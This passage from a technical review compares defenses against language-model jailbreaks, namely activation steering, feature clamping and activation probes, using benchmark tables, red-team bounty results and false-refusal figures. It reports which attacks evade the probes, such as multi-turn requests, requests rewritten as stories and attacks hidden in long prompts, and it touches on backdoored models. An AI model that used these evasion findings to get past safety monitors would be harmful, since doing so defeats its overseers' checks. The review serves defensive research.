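where β sets the penalty on size. This is a regression with an exact solution, W = RMᵀPᵀ(PMMᵀPᵀ + βPPᵀ)⁺, in which ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalized matrix inverse. On Llama-3.1-8B the whole procedure took 90 seconds, while training the model to refuse on the same amount of data took 20 minutes.

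For example, suppose the hidden states are two-dimensional and the sampled harmless ones are (2, 0) and (4, 0). Then HHᵀ has 20 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is (0, 1), so P sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second.

- A new harmless state (3, 0.1) becomes (0, 0.1), so 0.1 leaks into the edit.
- A harmful state (1, 2) becomes (0, 2), so 2 gets through.

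If W turns (0, 2) into exactly r, the harmful request gets the full refusal vector and the harmless one gets 5 percent of it, which is probably too little to notice. But an unusual harmless state such as (3, 2) would also get the full vector, and a harmful state such as (5, 0) would get nothing. The mathematics guarantees only that the edit vanishes on the directions that the harmless sample covers.

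In a real model even that is approximate. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, while a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. With that many prompts, the hidden states will generally have at least a small component in every direction, so no eigenvalue will be exactly zero. They therefore treated the smallest 60 percent of the eigenvalues as zero. On harmless test prompts, between 0.7 and 4.1 percent of a hidden state's squared length fell outside the protected directions, depending on the layer. The part outside therefore had roughly 8 to 20 percent of the hidden state's length before W acts on it.

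### What AlphaSteer preserved

The researchers attacked each model with seven types of jailbreak built on 100 harmful questions. None of these types appeared in the training data. In the table, defense is the percentage of jailbreak prompts that the model refused. Utility is the average of four scores: the share of safe XSTest prompts answered, the win rate against the undefended model on general instructions (50 by definition for the undefended model), accuracy on GSM8K, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

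| | Llama-3.1-8B: defense | Llama-3.1-8B: utility | Qwen2.5-7B: defense | Qwen2.5-7B: utility | Gemma-2-9B: defense | Gemma-2-9B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48.0 | 67.1 | 20.6 | 77.6 | 24.7 | 63.8 |
| Always-on refusal vector | 100.0 | 29.1 | 100.0 | 19.7 | 99.4 | 2.4 |
| CAST | 80.6 | 30.2 | 67.3 | 30.1 | 73.0 | 25.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 84.4 | 43.6 | 86.6 | 33.9 | 70.1 | 58.4 |
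| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 67.3 | 97.3 | 75.9 | 98.2 | 62.4 |

(Three of the printed defense averages for Llama differ from the mean of the seven attacks, by up to 2.6 points. The order of the methods in the table stays the same.)

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the protection of always-on steering and at least 97 percent of each model's utility. Some of the lost utility came from false refusals, as the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models answered fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The two mathematics scores are based on only 100 questions each, so differences of a few points mean little.

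Protection can depend sharply on the dose. Against one attack that scrambles the text of a request, Llama refused 2 percent of prompts at a dose of 0.4, 49 percent at 0.45 and 99 percent at 0.5, the dose used in the main tests.

The defenses compared with AlphaSteer did suspiciously badly. Zou and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues both found that circuit breakers reduced capability only slightly. Yet in the AlphaSteer tests by Sheng and colleagues, circuit breakers cut GSM8K accuracy from 81 to 48 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96 to 17 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. The studies used different models, but losses that large suggest the defense was poorly tuned. People usually spend more effort tuning their own method than its competitors, and the main tests of every design described here come from the people who proposed it. AlphaSteer's results against the undefended models are therefore more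 informative than its lead over other defenses.

### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) steer along a direction related to character rather than refusal. Many jailbreaks tell a model to play someone who would comply. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and subtracted the average hidden state during full role-play from the average during ordinary answers. The resulting direction v, the Assistant Axis, measures how close the model is to its usual helpful persona. In their tests, hidden states near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

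Activation capping, despite its name, sets a floor τ under the projection onto this axis:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The edit leaves the hidden state h unchanged when the projection h·v is above the floor, and otherwise adds just enough of v to reach the floor. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2.6. With a floor of 2, h stays the same. With a floor of 4, the edit adds 1.4v, giving (3.84, 2.12). A request whose projection is just below the floor gets a tiny edit, so a small error in placing the floor does less damage than a small error in a gate's threshold.

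The researchers recorded projections for 912,000 answers, some ordinary and some in character, and tried floors at several percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. They note that the average projection for ordinary answers is also near this value. If so, a good share of ordinary answers must fall below the floor and be pushed up slightly, which makes capping less selective than its formula suggests.

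They capped activations in eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, harmful answers fell by nearly 60 percent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence held up overall, and some rose slightly. Llama 3.3 70B is by far the largest model on which anyone has tested the designs in this section.

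A 60 percent cut still leaves two in five of the harmful answers, on a type of jailbreak that suits the method. The researchers also chose the reported settings from many combinations based on their results on these same tests, which tends to inflate the results. They included no benchmark of false refusals and didn't run always-on steering on the four capability tests.

In conversation, capping seems gentler than a refusal vector. When a user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, the capped model accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested lawful alternatives.

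### Harmless requests unlike the sample

All these designs learn what is normal from a sample of requests, and the most striking failure so far came on requests that differed from the sample. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, CAST scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks with all three models. They checked the gate's scores on Llama-3.1-8B and found that most mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. Always-on steering with Sheng and colleagues' own refusal vector did less damage, and Llama still scored 65 percent on GSM8K.

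Some of this may be due to poor tuning. Lee and colleagues had published settings for harmful prompts for seven models, but not for these three, so Sheng and colleagues had to find their own. Still, Lee and colleagues couldn't have found the problem with their test, because all its harmless prompts came from the same general collection as the sample.

AlphaSteer's harmless sample included 900 mathematics problems, which gave it an advantage. When Sheng and colleagues removed them, the largest change was on Qwen2.5-7B, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 95 to 91 percent. The other scores moved by two points or less. Mathematics problems evidently share most of their directions with the remaining prompts. Those prompts' directions covered 92 percent of the squared length of the mathematics problems' hidden states, down from 97 percent before the removal.

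Shrinking the whole sample reduced utility far more. Cutting it from 14,000 harmless prompts to 3,000 lowered Llama's utility from 67.3 to 52.9, and cutting it to 1,000 lowered utility further, though the defense rate rose to 99.7 percent. A smaller sample protects fewer directions, so AlphaSteer behaves more like always-on steering, which blocks attacks well but makes the model less useful.

The share of eigenvalues treated as zero has a similar effect. At 10 percent, Llama kept all of its utility but refused only 81.8 percent of jailbreaks. At 99 percent, it refused 98.8 percent, but its utility dropped to 42.1. Between 30 and 60 percent, it refused about 92 percent with no measurable loss of utility. Selective steering still involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but on this model the trade-off was minor across a wide range of settings.

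A study of models that take images complicates the explanation. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied null-space steering to MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2-VL, adding a term to the regression for directions linked to harmful images. On the most heavily altered images, attack success fell from 54–76 percent to 7–13 percent, with almost no added time per token. Seven of nine utility scores rose slightly, and the largest loss was 1.4 points.

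Yet Zhu and colleagues found that utility stopped improving at about eight harmless samples. Eight hidden states can protect at most eight directions out of thousands, so the null space can hardly explain why these models stayed useful. Perhaps the altered images produce hidden states so unusual that an edit fitted to them barely changes ordinary ones. In that case, the results are weak evidence about harmful requests in plain text, which look much more like harmless ones.

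A harmless request can also differ from the sample in its language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that activation-capping floors set on English text do not transfer to other languages. The study projects the average ordinary hidden state in each language onto the English Assistant Axis and compares it with the English floor in Qwen3-32B. Where the average is below the floor, capping would edit a typical harmless answer in that language, even though the model is behaving normally.

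These defenses are mostly untested on newer kinds of model. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether AlphaSteer works on larger models or on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode and acknowledge that none of their models was at the frontier. A defense that runs on every token has many more chances to make small, unneeded edits during a long chain of thought, and no one has yet measured whether the effects of those edits accumulate.

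## The case for reading hidden states without editing them

A probe reads hidden states without editing them, so it adds no small errors that could build up over a long answer. It can reduce usefulness only through false alarms, and a company can estimate their number from its own traffic. Damage from steering is harder to find because it can appear in any ability that nobody thought to test.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use this approach in models they offer to the public. It requires better probes than the simple, single-layer ones that did slightly worse than rerouting in 2024. Anthropic's newer probe reads every layer, and both companies now combine the scores of neighboring tokens.

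### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a constitution, a written list of rules about what to block and what to allow. An earlier version checked requests and answers separately, and attackers got past it with answers that looked harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore score the request together with the answer so far.

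At each token t, their probe computes

z_t = w·ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is a single list containing the token's hidden states from all the layers, w holds one learned weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. The second line applies the logistic function, which turns the score z_t into a probability of harm. A score of 0 means 50 percent, 3 means about 95 percent and −3 means about 5 percent.

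One odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless text, so in training the probe averages the scores of the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 20 and the other 15 score −3, the average is about −1.6, which still counts as harmless. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Training raises another problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before it has seen the rest. A conversation that ends in weapons instructions may start just like a harmless chemistry lesson. If the training penalized every token equally, the probe would learn to treat that shared opening as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently considers the text:

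L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

In this formula, z̄_t is the averaged score, σ is the logistic function, y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how much extra weight high scores get.

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −2 and 3. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992.

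- If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.07, compared with 2.06 under equal weights. The probe pays almost nothing for treating the opening as harmless, because it recognized the harm later.
- If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.03, compared with 1.06 under equal weights. The false alarm at the end dominates, which is appropriate because a single alarm is enough to stop an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. When the probe read all layers, attacks succeeded about 1.4 percent of the time, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe almost matched a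 separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models.

However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. WildChat covers all kinds of conversation, so two defenses with the same refusal rate there can refuse chemists' harmless requests at quite different rates.

### Why a cascade can tolerate false alarms

In a cascade, a cheap first check decides which requests need a more expensive one. Anthropic's probe scores all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as text, and the system combines the two scores:

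z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

A false alarm from the probe therefore usually leads to a second check rather than a refusal. If the probe gives a harmless question a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −6, the combined score is −1.6. That is below a final threshold of 0, so the user would not notice the false alarm.

This lets the developer set the first threshold low, which is necessary because the classifier never checks an attack that the probe misses.

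Combining the probe's score with the classifier's also works better than using the classifier alone. On the stored attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so each could catch attacks that the other missed. The researchers chose the weights for this experiment using the test data, which can inflate the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

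### Results on real traffic and against paid attackers

Cunningham and colleagues ran the cascade on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scores real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of requests to a second check, and the combined check flagged 0.05 percent, or 50 in every 100,000. The probe alone would have refused about 110 times as many requests at the same threshold. Some of the flagged requests were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the rate of false refusals would be below 0.05 percent.

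To test the system's protection, the researchers paid outsiders to attack it, with rewards of up to $35,000. Attackers looked for one method that would get the model to answer all eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an undefended model's answer. Detail matters because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Two attacks on the earlier system cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other.

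In an estimated 1,736 hours, no attacker obtained all eight answers. After 30 hours, one attacker found a high-risk jailbreak, defined as a method that works on more than five of the questions. The table compares the four systems that Anthropic tested.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
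| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

The cascade with a probe has the lowest rate of jailbreaks per query, but the counts are too small to show that it is the safest. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 percent chance of no more than one. The tests also differed in which models the systems guarded, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards.

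None of the paid attackers found a method that got all eight questions answered against the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with 0.38 percent for the first published version of Constitutional Classifiers. Most of the improvement doesn't come from the probe, because their own rebuilt version of that design, which has no probe, had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent. Two other systems without a probe, the single classifier for the whole exchange and the cascade of two text classifiers, refused slightly less than the cascade with a probe. The main benefit of adding the probe was that the system needed much less compute for about the same refusals and protection.

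### Google's probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, at one layer in the middle of the model. Cybersecurity is hard for a probe because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and both can sound like ordinary programming questions.

The researchers trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short and single-turn. They deliberately tested on traffic that differed from the training data, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. Some older designs failed completely on these long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt misses a short harmful request because the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still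 almost exactly −1.

Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but a long prompt can have hundreds of thousands of scores, and any one of them can cause a false alarm. One such design caught all the attacks hidden in long prompts but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. A small network gives each token a value v, for how harmful it looks, and a weight α, for how much it should count. The probe takes the weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

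score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j), with j running from t − 9 to t

The probe has ten sets of values and weights, called heads, which can respond to different signs of harm. The researchers trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

The table compares this probe with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge that reads the prompt as text. The attention probe also uses learned weights but averages over the whole prompt. All figures are percentages.

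| | Plain average | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Security questions | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Hidden in very long prompts | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
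| Spread over several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The new design solved most of the long-prompt problem without training on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Other changes in traffic remained hard to handle. The selected probe missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than two fifths of those rewritten as stories. The language model missed about half as many of each.

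These error rates also depend on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. When they raised the ratio to 50 to 1, false alarms on ordinary coding requests fell from 0.7 to 0.2 percent, but the share of short attacks the probe missed rose from 8.6 to 16.7 percent.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only those in between to a language model. Sending 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars overlap. Anthropic's probe can't flag a request by itself, so Anthropic's cascade protects better against the probe's false alarms.

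It is unclear whether Anthropic's probe would handle very long prompts better. Cunningham and colleagues cut their stored exchanges to 20,000 tokens, and Kramár and colleagues didn't test probes that read every layer. Kramár and colleagues did test a simple linear probe with a running average, which flagged 13.6 percent of the long harmless prompts. But they acknowledge that they had tuned their training for larger probes, and their linear probes did worse than similar ones in earlier work.

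Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the probes against cyber misuse that Google has deployed in Gemini. They report error rates on test sets but no production refusal rate to compare with Anthropic's 0.05 percent.

### GAVEL and rules that people can read

A probe's score doesn't show what triggered it. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, discussing taxes or telling someone to click on something. The network reads the outputs of the model's attention steps and can detect several elements on one token. Written rules then combine the elements, so the rule for tax scams, for example, triggers when a conversation contains both threats and discussion of taxes.

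People can inspect and change such rules without retraining the network, and can see when a rule is too broad. For example, the rule for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics, which seems to cover a student's essay on voting systems.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, with 500 harmless conversations on related topics for each. GAVEL flagged between 0 and 2 percent of these harmless conversations. A classifier they trained on whole categories of misuse flagged 7 percent on average, and 35 percent of those related to phishing. GAVEL missed some misuse, including 14 percent of the tax scams. It also worked in other languages, unlike the floors used in activation capping. Trained on English examples, it caught 86 to 98 percent of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, with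 at most 2 percent false alarms.

On more general conversations, the false alarm rate was 0.8 percent for DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, but 8.8 percent for UltraChat. The UltraChat rate is about one ordinary conversation in eleven, which is too many for a public chatbot to refuse. Rozenfeld and colleagues consider it an advantage that GAVEL needs no harmless training data, but the lack of such data may be why it does badly on UltraChat. It may also be because they usually apply a rule to the whole conversation, so two unrelated remarks many turns apart can together trigger it.

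The good results on related topics may also be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4.1 generated both the training examples and the test conversations. The study measures only detection, not what happens to users after a rule triggers.

### Broad coverage and lost answers

Constitutional Classifiers++ reports a 0.05 percent refusal rate for a defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people ask about anything close to these subjects, which makes a low rate easier to reach. The low overall rate can also hide a much higher rate for the people who do. For instance, if 1 percent of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals were among them, the defense would refuse 5 percent of those requests.

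Anthropic has since used the same design on a broader subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes a cyber safeguard in which a probe screens all traffic, and the probe and a language model classifier then decide together. In a test of whether the model could write working exploits for software flaws, the safeguard flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but the model worked for 27 turns on average before the safeguard stopped it.

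Fable 5 also blocks many harmless requests on purpose. A cybersecurity request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic intends the safeguards to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic says the successor model, Fable 5.1, blocks the same kinds of risky exchange but allows some searching for software vulnerabilities.

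Broad coverage can sharply increase refusals, as it did for biology queries to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it didn't want to delay the release while it developed a more precise classifier. An update in August cut blocked biology requests by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic describes this safeguard only as a classifier, so it may not include a probe, but any gate involves the same choice about coverage.

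As with gated steering, the user can lose the whole answer to a false alarm, or the rest of it if the model has already begun to write. Fable 5 reduces this loss by passing flagged requests to a weaker model. In Anthropic's own apps this happens automatically, and the user sees which model answered. The standard developer API still blocks flagged requests by default.

The weaker model may be enough for a student, but some professionals need the stronger one. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. A more accurate probe wouldn't change that, because Anthropic blocks these requests by policy. The company plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

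## The case that editing hidden states damages unrelated abilities

A false alarm from a probe denies the user an answer, but steering can also make a model answer incorrectly when it doesn't refuse. The clearest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini safer by clamping a refusal feature. The model refused more unsafe requests, but it also became much worse at history, arithmetic and nearly everything else they tested.

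### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer, using about two billion tokens of web text and chat. The autoencoder had 24,576 features, with 32 active on each token. To find features that drive refusal, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each of these to 12 in turn and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that often hide the request in fiction or role-play. Clamping feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most, from 58 to 97 percent.

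For the main tests, they clamped this feature to 10 or 12 on every request. They compared this with a system prompt telling the model to be responsible, and with attention steering, which makes some attention heads give that prompt more weight. All figures are percentages. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| | No defense | System prompt | Attention steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
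|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 56.4 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6 | 55.2 | 71.5 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 68.0 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 83.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Clamping to 12 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 38 points and refusals of safe ones by 62. The trade-off was especially poor for the last increase, from 10 to 12, which raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 5 points but lowered MMLU scores by 23 points and GSM8K scores by 34.

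The system prompt hardly affected the capability scores, but it stopped far fewer unsafe WildGuard prompts. On Crescendo, an attack that leads the model toward a harmful answer over several turns, clamping to 12 cut the attack's success rate from 55.9 to 32.6 percent. This can't be compared with the system prompt's result, because the paper reports a success rate of 29.4 percent in its main results and 71.2 percent in its appendix. O'Brien and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how hard it is to use a language model as the judge.

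### Wrong answers without refusals

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers. A model that refuses more will refuse some benchmark questions too, and each refusal would count as a wrong answer, but this model attempted the questions and got them wrong.

The errors fit general damage better than avoidance of grim topics, which should have lowered accuracy mainly in subjects such as history and law. World history did fall furthest, from 81 to 27 percent, but marketing fell from 89 to 41 and astronomy from 77 to 39. College mathematics fell least, from 35 to 30 percent, but it had little room to fall because guessing among four options scores 25. On MMLU as a whole, the steered model lost about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy. It also picked option C far more often than any other letter, so part of the drop may come from how it chooses answers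 rather than from lost knowledge. That bias can't explain the drop on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number.

The autoencoder itself doesn't explain the losses either. Running the hidden states through it without clamping anything lowered MMLU by only 2.3 points and raised GSM8K by 3.2.

### The philosophy feature

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether steering toward refusal makes a model less capable only because it makes the model more cautious. They amplified feature 216, which makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the steered model credited their creation to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing" and then described Turing machines. It also brought up Kant when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription.

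Amplifying this feature could reduce benchmark accuracy more than amplifying the refusal feature. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the losses come from feature steering in general rather than from a trade-off between safety and capability.

The control is good evidence that safety isn't the cause, because a feature with no obvious connection to safety did as much damage. It is weaker evidence about feature steering in general, because it covers only one feature, which came from the same list of 52 that were active during a refusal. The researchers didn't try steering in a random direction by the same amount, which would have shown whether any change that large breaks the model.

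### Lower doses

Supporters of steering can reply that features can be clamped less strongly. The replication on Llama 3.1 8B gives them some support, because it covers a wide range of clamp values. These values depend on the feature and the autoencoder, so 3 on Llama is not directly comparable to 12 on Phi. The table shows results for the better of the two Llama features, in percent.

| Clamp value | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
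|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1.5 | 72.8 | 6.9 | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| 2.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4.0 | 84.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

At an edit strength of 1.5, the model refused 13 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts, while its score fell 2.4 points on MMLU and did not fall on GSM8K. Raising the strength from 2.5 to 3.0 added only two points of refusals but lowered the GSM8K score by 54 points. Because refusals rose smoothly, a developer who chose the strength by refusal rate alone would not see the sudden loss of arithmetic ability.

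The paper's main text almost certainly contains a copying error that makes the Llama results look worse than they were. Its table for the 2.5 setting lists 60.65 percent both as GSM8K accuracy and as the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts, which would mean that steering raised false refusals on XSTest from 8 percent to 61 percent. The fuller table in the appendix gives 8.00 percent for XSTest, the same as without steering. False refusals on WildGuard did rise, as shown above.

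Whether a low dose is enough depends on the attack. O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini to 4 and tested the model on attack strings that they had optimized against it with steering off. Success fell from 53.8 to 13.0 percent, while MMLU lost 3 points and GSM8K gained 2. Against PAIR, which keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the steered model's answers, they tested only feature 22373, and low doses did very little:

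| Clamp value | None | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success (%) | 91.4 | 86.9 | 82.0 | 70.3 | 41.1 | 10.0 |

The dose that held PAIR's success rate to 10 percent also cut the MMLU score to 36. Doses of this feature that did little damage to the model's abilities barely hindered an attacker who could try again, so the high doses in this paper weren't simply careless.

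The damage also depends on which feature is clamped. Clamping feature 20528, the other refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, to 12 kept GSM8K accuracy at 76.9 percent and raised false refusals on WildGuard only to 19.5 percent. However, the model refused fewer unsafe prompts (79.1 percent), and its MMLU score still fell by 11 points. Clamping both features to 12 did more damage than clamping either one alone. The model refused 90.3 percent of safe WildGuard prompts, and its GSM8K accuracy was 8.3 percent.

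O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the refusal feature's existing activity, hoping that ordinary prompts would activate it too little to matter. Multiplying by 100 did not hurt accuracy, but multiplying by 500 cut MMLU accuracy to 1.8 percent, far below guessing, so the model had evidently stopped giving valid answers. The feature must therefore be at least slightly active on ordinary exam questions. The 500-fold increase raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts by only one point.

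### Small autoencoders

The other common reply is that the autoencoder was too small. When an autoencoder has few features, one feature may represent refusal and several other things, which a larger autoencoder might separate. O'Brien and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Their autoencoder had less than a thousandth as many features as the largest one Templeton and colleagues trained.

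The reply is plausible, but it can't fully explain the damage, because Sheng and colleagues found that adding a plain refusal vector, without any autoencoder, also severely degrades ordinary performance in some models. Recent work hasn't settled how much a larger autoencoder would help. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant new method, doesn't test this, since its autoencoders are eight times as wide as the model's hidden state, the same ratio as in Phi-3 Mini. It does test whether a more careful edit avoids the damage.

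### REINS

Ding and colleagues argue that amplifying refusal alone can be too weak, because the features that support the harmful answer stay active. REINS therefore edits both kinds of feature. It works in four steps:

1. The unsteered model writes the beginning of an answer, which the user never sees.
2. An attribution method estimates how much each autoencoder feature supported that beginning, and REINS selects the strongest 12.
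3. The model starts again with those features set to zero on every token it writes.
4. For the first eight tokens, REINS also strengthens two features that are typical of refusals.

These settings are for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model without chat training. Ding and colleagues tested it on 300 harmful requests set in plausible contexts, such as a screenplay or a security exercise. Harmful answers fell from 90.3 to 26.3 percent, and clear refusals rose from 3.7 to 63.7 percent.

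The losses on multiple-choice tests looked moderate and were much smaller than Phi-3 Mini's at either clamp value. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 50.0 to 45.4, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 40.0 to 35.1. But the results for written answers were very different. The table includes three earlier autoencoder methods that Ding and colleagues adapted for comparison. IFEval measures how often a model follows exact instructions, such as those about length or format.

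| | MMLU-Pro (%) | GPQA (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.0 | 40.0 | 7.25 | 41.7 |
| SAE-SSV | 48.0 | 38.7 | 6.94 | 41.0 |
| Refusal-SAE | 48.0 | 40.0 | 3.06 | 27.1 |
| CorrSteer | 46.3 | 42.0 | 3.65 | 27.6 |
| REINS | 45.4 | 35.1 | 3.15 | 21.4 |

SAE-SSV and Refusal-SAE have the same MMLU-Pro score, but one preserved nearly all of the model's conversational ability while the other cut its MT-Bench score by more than half. CorrSteer improved on GPQA, but its written answers became much worse. Ding and colleagues describe the damage from REINS as "some reduction" in open-ended capability, which understates a drop from 7.25 to 3.15.

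False refusals probably account for only part of that drop. Even if every refusal received MT-Bench's lowest grade, 1, the steered model would have had to refuse about two thirds of the questions for refusals alone to explain the drop. It refused only 22.3 percent of safe prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, up from 3.7 percent without steering.

Refusal-SAE cites O'Brien and colleagues as its source, but they amplified a refusal feature, whereas it suppresses features that are more active on harmful prompts. Its poor results therefore don't replicate theirs. Ding and colleagues also set 14 randomly chosen features to zero as a control. This changed just 1 percent of the multiple-choice answers, so not every edit does harm. But the edit was mild, because most features are inactive on any given token and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing.

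### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues gave a general warning in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. They had tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a trigger in the prompt, in 16 models of up to eight billion parameters. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

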